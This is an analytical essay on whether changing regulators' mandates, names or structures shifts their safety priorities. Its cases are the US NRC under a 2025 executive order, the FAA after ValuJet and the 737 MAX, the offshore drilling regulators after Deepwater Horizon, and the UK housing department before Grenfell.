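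The order was also much more specific than the mission statement. It required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and capped the hourly fees it could collect from applicants, so that missing a deadline would cost the agency money. It also called for staff cuts, a smaller advisory committee, less burdensome inspections and a rewrite of the NRC's regulations within 18 months.

The order argued that the NRC had become too cautious. From 1954 to 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. Of those authorised since, only two had entered commercial operation. The order blamed this on the NRC, which it said tried to remove remote risks while ignoring harms such as air pollution from other energy sources. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) added that the country needed to depend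 less on foreign technology.

The reactor counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a regulator can only license plants that utilities apply to build. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Regulation accounted for part of the cost.

### New leaders and fewer staff

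The administration also changed who ran the NRC and whom they answered to. A February 2025 order extended White House review to independent agencies' rules. In June, Trump fired Hanson. A White House spokesperson, quoted in *Trump fires commissioner of preeminent nuclear safety institution*, said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". A commentary in Utility Dive predicted that the firing would have a chilling effect on the remaining commissioners. By March 2026, Ho Nieh was the NRC's third chairman in just over a year.

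According to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. That was a little under a fifth of its workforce, based on the NRC's 2025 estimate that 291 departures would mean an attrition rate of 10.8%. When it made that estimate, the agency was under a hiring freeze and had hired 105 people that fiscal year, about 172 fewer than the year before. It told senators that it did not expect to lay anyone off.

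A few of these people may have left because of the new mission. In the 2023 staff survey that Hanson cited, 83% of respondents identified with the old mission, and Besley and Ghatak would expect a change of mission to demotivate such employees. But in 2025 the government was offering employees across many agencies a paid exit, and the nuclear industry was hiring, so the new mission statement probably caused few of the departures.

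The ADVANCE Act had also given the NRC new powers to hire quickly, pay more and award bonuses, which could have strengthened its workforce. GAO found that in two years the agency had used only the power to award bonuses, giving 18 employees a total of $335,000.

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want more nuclear power. Former NRC commissioner Stephen Burns, with Ahn and colleagues (2025), argued in *Trump is Gutting the NRC. Nuclear Deployment Will Face the Consequences* that the industry's growth depends on a regulator the public trusts. Utility Dive's commentary went further and predicted that the loss of expertise would greatly slow licensing.

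### Faster licensing and new rules

Licensing has become faster, though some of the improvement came before the order. The NRC approved a small reactor design from NuScale about two months ahead of schedule, six days after Trump signed the order. Staff completed the safety review for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27. About two-thirds of those 18 months had passed before the order.

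After the order, the NRC changed its licensing targets to match the new deadlines. AI may also be helping to speed up reviews. In *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, Graham (2026) reports that Basia Sall, an NRC official, credited AI with taking months off reviews. Speed alone doesn't show that safety has lost priority, because a quicker review could be just as careful. To judge whether it has, outsiders would need to know which questions reviewers no longer ask.

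In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called it possibly the most consequential in a generation. The same month, the NRC proposed to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle, which for fifty years had required companies to reduce radiation doses below the legal limits where they reasonably could. The general limits would stay, but some workers could receive higher doses in special circumstances, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

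Supporters told Fortune (2026) that ALARA had given companies a "moving target", and an industry representative promised that plants would still try to keep doses down. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longstanding critic of the industry, warned that permitted doses could rise in certain cases. If companies do as they promise, average doses may hardly change, but the NRC would have given up its power to require them to try to keep doses down.

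In October 2026, the NRC finalised the first major reactor rule under the order. It lets applicants use test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department has authorised. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their reactor differs, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

A week later the NRC changed its hearings, in which opponents can challenge a licence. These hearings used to start only after staff had finished their technical review, and could take years. They will now run alongside the review, and the NRC aims to complete most within about a year. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that the standards for obtaining a licence stay the same.

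In November the agency narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose 1976 advice about Three Mile Island the staff had set aside. The committee will now concentrate on new designs and other significant safety issues. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the change. The Kemeny Commission had considered the committee overstretched, which is an argument for a narrower focus, but it had also noted that no other body independent of the NRC's staff regularly reviewed safety questions.

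### Fewer inspections

The clearest change in priority is in inspections. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for a new inspection programme which, with related changes, will reduce routine hours at operating plants by 38%. A draft seen by CNN would have cut hours for emergency preparedness by 56%, security by 48% and reactor safety by 30%, according to Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency*. In April the commissioners approved an overhaul that would reduce security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. By 2028, companies will lead the mock attacks that test their own guards while the NRC observes, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

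The NRC defended the cuts in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, arguing that plants have performed better since the current system began in 2000 and that many hours of inspection find very little. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors. NRC staff had already recommended trimming some inspections in 2019. Burns, who opposed much of what the administration was doing to the agency, told CNN that the reduction was not "evil" in itself but that the NRC would have to check its effects carefully.

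It will be difficult to judge safety from the number of inspection findings. The NRC is changing how it rates findings, so inspectors will document fewer problems of very low significance. The number of findings will probably fall even if plants get no safer, a problem methodologists call "instrumentation." Few findings may also mean that inspections deter carelessness. One NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident.

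In its instructions on the new programme, the commission told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's "resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing". In line with that shift, a reorganisation plan seen by E&E News would create an office for advanced reactors and close the one that coordinates security and emergency response. Kemeny criticised almost the same emphasis on licensing over oversight in 1979, though the plants have now performed better for decades. The NRC still takes enforcement action. In autumn 2026 it sent the nuclear company Holtec a formal letter after an inspection found a "chilled work environment", in which employees hesitate to raise safety concerns.

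Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, thinks the more serious loss is independence. She told CNN that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator, and compared the risk with Japan's before Fukushima. The comparison is only partly apt because White House control differs from capture by companies, although both can lead a regulator to let plants check themselves.

### Mission statement, order or people?

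The reasons that the NRC gave for each change help to separate the possible causes.

| Change by November 2026 | Reason or source the NRC gave | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff guidance and performance measures | The ADVANCE Act, and later the order | New chairmen |
| 38% fewer routine inspection hours | Better plant performance, technology, the Act and the order | Fewer staff, and older proposals for cuts |
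| Faster hearings | The Act and the order | Demand for new reactors |
| Use of other departments' test data | The order | Demand for new reactors |
| Narrower role for the advisory committee | The order's deadlines | New chairmen |
| Proposal to drop ALARA | The order | Long-standing industry objections |
| About 500 fewer staff | Mostly retirements, according to GAO | Resignation offers, the hiring freeze and better-paid jobs in industry |

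The order is the best explanation for the changes that it specified and the mission statement does not mention, such as those involving radiation models and the advisory committee. The committee's new rule repeats the order's phrase "truly novel or noteworthy". The rule on test data uses the mission statement's words about "safe and secure use and deployment", but its explanation begins with the order. In that case, the mission statement provided wording for a decision that the president had already required.

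The Act is partly responsible for the changes to inspections and hearings. It required the NRC to update its oversight, among many other tasks, and the agency had completed 30 of 36 milestones by November 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *December Regulatory Implementation Summary* (2025). But the mission statement was only one of these tasks. The NRC also has an incentive to cite the Act whenever it can, because both parties supported it and a statute is a firmer legal basis than an order.

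The mission statement was in place for only four months before the order, and in that time it led mainly to guidance. It might have had more effect by 2027, particularly through performance measures, but the order came too soon to tell. The effects of personnel changes are just as hard to separate from those of the order, because the president who issued it also chose the chairmen and fired a commissioner who had read the Act narrowly.

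The Act's wording may have mattered most because the White House could quote it in the order. Hanson and the NRC's lawyers had treated the wording as compatible with a purely regulatory agency, but within months the White House was citing the same sentence to show that Congress wanted the NRC to facilitate nuclear power. Trump could probably have demanded most of the same changes without it, since other agencies received orders to deregulate in 2025 without new mission statements from Congress. A later president could revoke the order in a day, but the law would still require the mission statement. If the NRC then restored its inspection hours, the order and the people behind it would look like the main cause of the cuts. If it didn't, the new mission might be responsible, or the agency might be unable to replace the inspectors it had lost.

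## Aviation and offshore drilling: removing promotion from the regulator's job

The US regulators of aviation and offshore drilling each lost a role in promoting their industry after a disaster. In 1996 Congress amended the mandate of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but left its name and organisation unchanged. In 2010 and 2011 the interior secretary renamed the drilling regulator and broke it up, while the statute it enforced stayed the same. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of a mandate's wording from the effect of a new name and structure.

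### The 1996 amendment

The FAA was created to promote aviation as well as regulate it. In the Federal Aviation Act, the U.S. Congress (1958) told the agency's head to regulate air commerce in the way that would "best promote its development and safety". The Act also told the head to consider "the promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics" to be in the public interest.

On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics thought the FAA had let the airline cut costs at the expense of safety. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* reports that the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, called on Congress to re-examine the agency's two roles. Congress did so that October.

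The amendment is section 401 of *104th Congress Public Law 264*, headed "Elimination of dual mandate". It made safety and security "the highest priorities in air commerce" and told the FAA to regulate in the way that best promotes safety. That instruction didn't mention the industry's development. The amendment also deleted the word "promoting" from the FAA's duty to promote, encourage and develop civil aeronautics, but it kept the duty to encourage and develop and added the words "including new aviation technology".

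The House of Representatives also wanted to remove promotion from another section on the FAA's duties. The final law used the Senate's milder wording there, and that section's heading still includes "Promotion of civil aeronautics". Congress also kept a separate duty to promote commercial space launches, which the FAA had taken over a year earlier. The voters' guide Vote Smart, in *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*, is therefore wrong to describe the FAA as responsible only for promoting safety after the amendment.

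The U.S. Congress negotiators who settled the amendment's final text wrote in their conference report that they did not intend it "to require any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict between promotion and safety. By their own account, the amendment was largely symbolic, which fits Edelman's description of reassuring statutes.

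The government's leaders barely mentioned the end of the dual mandate. Clinton (1996), in *Statement on Signing the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, discussed security checks, airport funding and "an improved FAA-aviation industry partnership", but not this change. Peña had asked for it, but *Statement of U.S. Transportation Secretary Federico Pena* (1996) does not mention it, and neither does the statement FAA head David Hinson issued when Clinton signed the bill. Two days earlier, after a power failure at an air traffic centre in Phoenix, Hinson had called passengers' safety "our number one priority". The FAA's leaders evidently believed they were already doing what the new text required. A new mission can hardly become a focal point, in Tirole's sense, if nobody draws officials' attention to it.

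The next section of the same law may have done more for safety. It let the FAA keep safety information confidential if an airline had volunteered it and disclosure would discourage others from doing the same. Airlines and pilots have since reported many problems through voluntary programmes. Safety experts partly credit these programmes for the steep fall in American airline deaths after the 1990s, so the fall is weak evidence that the new mandate worked.

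Parts of the FAA also seem to have continued to see airlines as clients. In 2003 the agency began a "customer service initiative" that treated the companies it regulated as customers. In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying dozens of aircraft that had missed mandatory checks for cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, where lawmakers criticised the initiative at a hearing in 2008. One supervisor's decision doesn't show how the whole agency behaved, but it was the sort that the 1996 text should have discouraged.

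### Boeing and delegated certification

The most thorough examination of the FAA's priorities followed two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. The FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017.

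The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to private individuals and companies. Before 2009, the FAA appointed many of the Boeing engineers who did this work. Under the newer Organization Designation Authorization system, Boeing selected and managed these engineers. A few dozen FAA staff supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers.

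In October 2018, about three weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress passed a law that set the FAA the objective of making full use of delegation and required it to measure its progress. Congress had now given officials both a general statement, from 1996, that safety came first and a recent instruction, with measures attached, to rely more on manufacturers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that the measures would have more influence.

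In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published the *Final Committee Report* after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. They faulted Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture.

Much of the investigators' case against the FAA concerns delegation. They documented four instances in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to represent its interests. In 2013, for example, one such employee agreed with colleagues not to emphasise that MCAS was a new function, because that could increase costs and lead to more scrutiny and pilot training. In another case, four of these employees knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly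 in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, and the pilot considered the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of the four had told the FAA.

These employees had reason to be cautious, since Boeing paid them. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure" and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. However, 90% said they felt comfortable raising such pressure with their managers.

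FAA managers made some of the questionable decisions themselves. They overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on several design issues, including lightning protection on the 787. The FAA also exempted the MAX from a requirement for a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Boeing had argued that installing it would be impractical and too expensive. The FAA made this direct choice between safety and cost long after Congress had made safety the highest priority.

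The FAA faced another such choice after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

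### Mandate, money, expertise or delegation?

The House committee's findings on FAA oversight concern delegation, poor communication and managers who sided with Boeing, not the wording of the agency's mandate. The investigators treated safety as the FAA's established mission and asked why the agency had failed to carry it out.

The Transportation Department's inspector general came to a similar conclusion in 2021. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, partly because Boeing had presented it as a minor modification and partly because FAA offices had not shared information. The inspector general also found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old aircraft designs, and that engineers supervising Boeing struggled to balance oversight with certification work.

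Expertise and resources also mattered, but their effects are hard to separate from those of delegation. An agency that delegates more of its technical work to companies needs fewer specialists, and over time may have too few to notice when a company leaves something out. Hiring more engineers would not fully solve the problem if managers overruled them.

In January 2020, however, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the certification system, including delegation, effective. European and Canadian regulators, whose mandates differed from the FAA's, had also accepted the MAX, relying heavily on the FAA's work. An FAA with no duty to promote aviation might therefore well have missed the same fault.

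The mandate could still have contributed indirectly. Researchers who surveyed the FAA's safety staff in late 2019 listed "FAA role confusion" among the agency's main problems. In the certification service, 56% of respondents thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Many staff also believed senior leaders were too concerned with the industry's business goals. This resembles the "fuzzy" missions that Dewatripont and colleagues link to weak incentives. But the survey took place months after the second crash, when morale was low, and nobody had asked the same questions before 1996.

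The committee ended its account by noting that Boeing seemed to be dropping "MAX" in favour of "737-8". The investigators thought the new name might help with public relations but would not fix the culture of either Boeing or the FAA.

### Stricter oversight under the same mandate

Congress responded in December 2020 by changing how delegation worked. It required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, barred managers from interfering with those employees, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA's mandate already put safety first, so Congress did not need to amend it again.

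In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded about 170 similar aircraft the next day. It then limited Boeing to 38 new 737s a month and put more inspectors in the company's factories. FAA administrator Michael Whitaker told senators that the agency had been "too hands off", auditing paperwork when it should have been inspecting.

The FAA had become much stricter than it had been after the Lion Air crash, though its name and statement of priorities had not changed. Two disasters, a critical Congress and the fear of a third crash explain this better than anything in the 1996 text. The change was incomplete. The inspector general found in October 2024 that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving problems in Boeing's production were not effective. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents,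 concluded that inadequate FAA oversight had contributed to the Alaska Airlines accident.

In the autumn of 2025, the FAA began to relax some of its restrictions on Boeing. It let the company resume issuing some of the certificates that declare individual aircraft fit to fly, and raised the production limit to 42 a month. These decisions show that the FAA could tighten and loosen its oversight considerably without any change to its mandate. They do not necessarily mean that safety had lost priority, since the agency said it had reviewed Boeing's quality first.

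### The agency that leased the seabed

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had more roles than the FAA. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and inspected the companies' rigs. Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982, mainly because the government had been collecting royalties (payments that companies make for the oil and gas they extract) poorly. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* argues that the US Geological Survey had neglected royalties because it had other priorities, and that MMS then repeated the mistake with both royalties and inspections.

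Multitask theory suggests that safety would suffer most, because it was much harder to measure than leases and revenue, which came to billions of dollars a year.

The agency's files fit this prediction. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that MMS had accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses as Gulf of Mexico wildlife and did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. About six years before the disaster, a consultant had warned that the device meant to seal a well in an emergency might not work in deep water, but MMS required no changes.

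On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to split up MMS, saying it had "three distinct and conflicting missions", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011).

The reorganisation took more than a year. In June 2010 Salazar gave MMS an interim name, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, and a new head, the former Justice Department inspector general Michael Bromwich. Revenue collection moved to a separate office that October. In October 2011 the rest of the agency was split into two bureaus, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which handled inspections and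 safety rules.

Salazar announced the split before the independent commission that investigated the spill began its work, and so before anybody could know how much MMS's structure had contributed to the disaster. In *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, the environmental group NRDC nonetheless credits the split to the commission.

### Did conflicting missions cause the failure?

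The National Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate the spill, called a "failure of industry management" the root cause of the blowout, as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017). But it also thought that MMS had been built to favour drilling, because its leasing and revenue goals conflicted with safety. The investigators found that the agency's structure had put energy development ahead of safety and the environment, according to *New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining*, a 2026 news report in which Donald Boesch, a scientist who served on the commission, appears.

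Carrigan's statistics showed lower scores for agencies that mix regulation with other work, but Carrigan doubts this explanation for MMS and gives more weight to politics. Presidents and members of Congress from both parties wanted more offshore oil, and the industry's record on spills had been improving. MMS therefore faced little pressure to be stricter, and a regulator with no other functions would have worked for the same politicians.

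Some support for this comes from Chris Oynes, who had run the MMS Gulf office and spoke to the New York Times after the spill. The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* uses his interview to argue that MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. The people who collected revenue also mostly worked in a separate division near Denver, far from the inspectors on the Gulf coast, so moving them to another office in 2010 probably did little to change how inspectors behaved.

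However, the same regional director oversaw both leasing and safety in the Gulf, and could be judged on how quickly drilling went ahead. The two explanations are also compatible, since politicians who want more oil can get it more easily from an official responsible for both jobs.

If the mixed structure was the main problem, the new, separate safety bureau should have been consistently stricter than MMS. If politics was the main problem, the bureau should have become stricter or more lenient as administrations changed.

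### A bureau with "Safety" in its title

Regulation became stricter after the spill, but much of the change came before the safety bureau existed. In October 2010 the interim agency issued new rules on well design and emergency equipment, and required companies to have safety management programmes. Its name did not include "safety", and it still handled both leasing and inspections. The spill, a new agency head and pressure from the White House are enough to explain the rules.

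BSEE had more resources than its predecessor, MMS, which had about 55 inspectors in the Gulf for thousands of wells and platforms at the time of the spill. That number rose by more than half over the next few years, and Congress raised the fees that companies paid for inspections. This was a substantive change, but the new inspectors could have done the same work in an undivided agency.

BSEE's later rules followed elections quite closely.

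| Year | Regulator | Administration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Interim bureau, before the split | Obama | New rules on well design and safety management |
| 2016 | BSEE | Obama | Stricter rules on well control and, with BOEM, on Arctic drilling |
| 2019 | BSEE | Trump | Relaxed parts of the well control rule |
| 2023 | BSEE | Biden | Restored some of the stricter requirements |
| 2026 | The merged agency | Trump | Proposed easing the Arctic rule |

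BSEE tightened the well control rule, relaxed it and tightened it again under different leaders, while its name and formal functions stayed the same. Scott Angelle, who became director in 2017, openly wanted to encourage more production, although BSEE had no leasing role to give it a stake in the result. This pattern favours Carrigan's explanation and agrees with Wood and Waterman's finding that appointments change agencies' behaviour more than reorganisations do.

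But the split went less far than the National Commission had recommended. The commission wanted an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, led by someone with a fixed term who would be harder for a new administration to replace. BSEE's director served at the pleasure of an interior secretary who was also responsible for selling leases. The government never tried the commission's version, so no one can judge from BSEE's record whether it would have worked.

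In 2016, almost six years after the spill, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that BSEE had not fully corrected weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement, and still relied on some procedures from before the disaster. In 2017 GAO faulted the bureau's leaders for starting reforms without finishing them. In 2021 it found that BSEE lacked a robust way to check the condition of active pipelines on the seabed. In 2024 it reported that companies had missed deadlines to plug or remove more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf, and that BSEE had not effectively enforced them.

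GAO did not compare BSEE with MMS, so these findings do not show that BSEE was worse. A new bureau also has to write procedures and hire specialists, which can delay other work for years. Still, BSEE, a single-purpose safety bureau, had serious gaps in safety enforcement long after the leasing staff had moved elsewhere.

### The 2026 reunion

On 3 April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would merge the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration (*Interior Department to merge offshore oil and gas regulatory agencies*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating it on 10 July (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). The merger puts leasing and safety back in one agency, and that agency's name does not include "safety".

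The department gave efficiency as its reason. Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals Administration* lists better coordination of leasing, permits, inspections and environmental oversight among the expected benefits. The department promised to keep all existing safety standards.

The first Trump administration had already considered a similar merger, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said that people had been discussing a reunion ever since the split, and that the plan did not come from oil industry pressure. A merger can improve efficiency, because a company that wants to drill has to satisfy both the leasing and the safety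 staff. Carrigan was wary of separating such closely linked work.

Democrats feared the merger would weaken oversight. Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior members of both houses asked GAO to investigate, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), also from Huffman's office. Their concern is reasonable even if the efficiency argument is sincere, because one head can now decide whether staff time goes to leases or inspections.

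The merged agency's first public steps were mostly about development. Schuler (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale* that within a week of the order the agency had released a proposed notice for what could be its first offshore lease sale for critical minerals. In August it proposed changes to the 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The department's announcement, reproduced in Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*, describes the changes as modernisation with strong safety oversight.

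The merger alone does not explain the Arctic proposal, because the administration had wanted the change for years. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, notes that this was its second attempt to roll back the Arctic safety requirements. The first came in 2020, even though leasing and safety were then in separate bureaus. The department must also have started preparing the new proposal before July, though the merger may have made the work simpler.

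*Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reports that at the end of August the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was about to leave for Halliburton, the oilfield services company that had done the cement work on the Macondo well. Officials may have future employers in mind while in office, though the move doesn't show that Giacona favoured the industry. Neither splitting nor merging the bureaus changed where their staff could work next.

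The Interior Department could reverse the 2011 split by order because Congress had never written it into law. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the main statute on offshore drilling, calls for "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards". The interior secretary therefore had a dual mandate before the spill, during the fifteen years of separate bureaus and after the merger. Congress would have to amend that statute to put safety first by law, as it did for aviation in 1996.

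## Signals without a new name, and a new name without a new law

Ministers can press an agency to change without altering its name or statute, as they did with Britain's housing department before the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. An agency's head can also change its name while leaving its statute and staff as they were. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed its name in 2018, but its statute stayed the same.

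### Grenfell Tower and "one in, one out"

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats. It killed 72 people, according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On*. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the concrete walls with combustible panels and insulation. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) examined why official guidance had not prevented this.

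The law required a building's outer walls to resist the spread of fire, and guidance from the Department for Communities and Local Government, called Approved Document B, advised builders how to comply. It let them judge the outer panels of tall buildings by a standard called Class 0, which covered only how the surface behaved in a fire. A panel with thin aluminium skins could meet Class 0 even if its plastic core burned fiercely. The department had learned this from a large test in 2001 but never published the results.

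In January 2011 the government adopted a "one in, one out" rule, under which a department could introduce a new regulation only if it made a compensating cut elsewhere. Ministers raised the requirement to two cuts in 2013 and three in 2016. The rule also applied to guidance if ignoring it could lead someone to break the law. In April 2011 the prime minister, David Cameron, told ministers they were personally accountable for the number of regulations their departments had. The department's name and the legal requirement for fire-resistant walls did not change.

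The rule soon affected a fairly small job, clarifying the guidance on outer walls. A coroner had asked the department to do this in March 2013, after a 2009 fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people. Officials thought clarification would count as more regulation because builders would have to spend time learning the new text, though James Wharton, who later became the responsible minister, thought it would count as less. The officials advised the secretary of state, Eric Pickles, that a full review would disrupt the construction industry. Brian Martin, who drafted that advice, accepted that the warning might have been included to please a department committed to deregulation. Pickles told the coroner to expect a new edition of the guidance in 2016 or 2017.

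In 2015 officials merged the work into a much wider review of building rules. They hoped ministers would be more likely to accept any new fire safety requirements if cuts in other areas offset them. The timetable now ran to 2019. Their advice to ministers emphasised savings to industry and did not make clear that some of the work affected people's lives. When Grenfell Tower burned, the department had not yet published the discussion paper meant to start the review.

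Officials never asked for fire safety guidance to be exempt from the rule, so no minister had to refuse. Bob Ledsome, who ran the building regulations division, thought an exemption would have been hard to get. Richard Harral, who reported to Ledsome, described a general view in government that regulation was bad. This is close to what the theory of career concerns predicts, since officials acted on what they believed their superiors wanted.

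Former ministers denied that they had wanted this. Pickles told the inquiry it was "ludicrous" to think that the policy covered building regulations. Documents from the time supported the officials, though both sides had reasons to shift the blame. Pickles had personally asked the government's deregulation committees to clear changes to building rules, and in 2013 had reproached the Welsh government for requiring sprinklers in new homes. The inquiry rejected his account and concluded that deregulation had so dominated thinking in the department that the department ignored or delayed "even matters affecting the safety of life".

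But the rule also gave officials a procedure to follow and costs to calculate, so the case doesn't show that ministers' words alone would have had the same effect.

### The warnings that officials set aside

A cross-party parliamentary group on fire safety wrote to the department at least 14 times between March 2014 and April 2017. In August 2014 it explained in detail what was wrong with Class 0. The minister, Stephen Williams, replied that nothing suggested the group's proposed changes were urgent. Martin, who had drafted the reply, told the inquiry that the proposals had not been consistent with government policy.

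Companies and inspectors also raised concerns. In July 2014 the National House Building Council, which inspects and approves new homes, told the department that its inspectors had been accepting a combustible insulation on tall buildings. Martin warned Harral and Ledsome that "possibly a lot" of blocks might need new cladding. The three decided to wait while the manufacturer did more tests.

In February 2016 Nick Jenkins, a director of a cladding company, wrote to Martin that many tall buildings had panels that did not comply with the guidance, and called this a grave concern. Martin answered that the text was "not really all that ambiguous" and told no senior official about the exchange.

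Deregulation explains the slow review better than it explains these responses. Martin said deregulation made progress on almost anything in government nearly impossible, but passing an email to a manager required no new regulation. The inquiry did not accept deregulation as an excuse, and it also blamed senior officials for leaving so much to one relatively junior colleague.

The department also had fewer people to deal with warnings. Its building regulations division had 14 construction professionals in 2006 and five technical specialists in 2015. Building regulation was not among the department's 20 top priorities (Stanley, 2022, *MHCLG and Grenfell*). The same governments cut budgets and deregulated, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

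Some of the failures predate the "one in, one out" rule. In 1999 a parliamentary committee warned that the government should not wait for a fatal fire before acting on cladding. In July 2009 the government's chief fire adviser wanted the law to require competent risk assessors for high-risk buildings. Louise Upton, an official, steered the adviser towards proposing a further review instead, partly because she thought the government did not want more regulation. So officials were already holding back proposals they thought ministers would not want, 18 months before the rule began.

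It is also uncertain whether a faster review would have saved the tower. The refurbishment finished in mid-2016, so an edition published on the promised schedule would probably have come too late. The coroner had asked for a revision of the passage on outer walls, and a quick one could have come in time. But the manufacturers had misled buyers about how their products behaved in fire, and clearer guidance might not have stopped them.

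After the fire, the government exempted fire safety regulations from the offsetting rule, but the wider idea has survived. In October, *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) proposed holding the total cost of British regulation flat by cutting existing rules to offset new ones.

### A duty to consider growth

Parliament has also written economic growth into regulators' mandates without renaming the regulators. Section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* requires regulators to consider the benefits of economic growth in their work, and in particular the importance of acting only when needed and in proportion. The government's explanatory notes to the Act cite a review that found regulators tended to treat growth as subsidiary to their other duties. The growth duty took effect on 29 March 2017, eleven weeks before the Grenfell fire and too late to have contributed to it.

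The duty covers several bodies that protect people from harm, including the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England. It gives them a weak dual mandate, because they must consider growth but may still decide that safety matters more.

The best evidence on its effects comes from the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 56 regulators, and 71% said they had done something differently because of the duty. Many of the changes were procedural, such as discussing growth at board meetings or adding it to impact assessments. The office reports that 35% had amended the criteria they use for decisions. This appears to be a share of the roughly 40 regulators that had made any change, not of all 56, so it probably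 represents 14 regulators, or a quarter of those surveyed.

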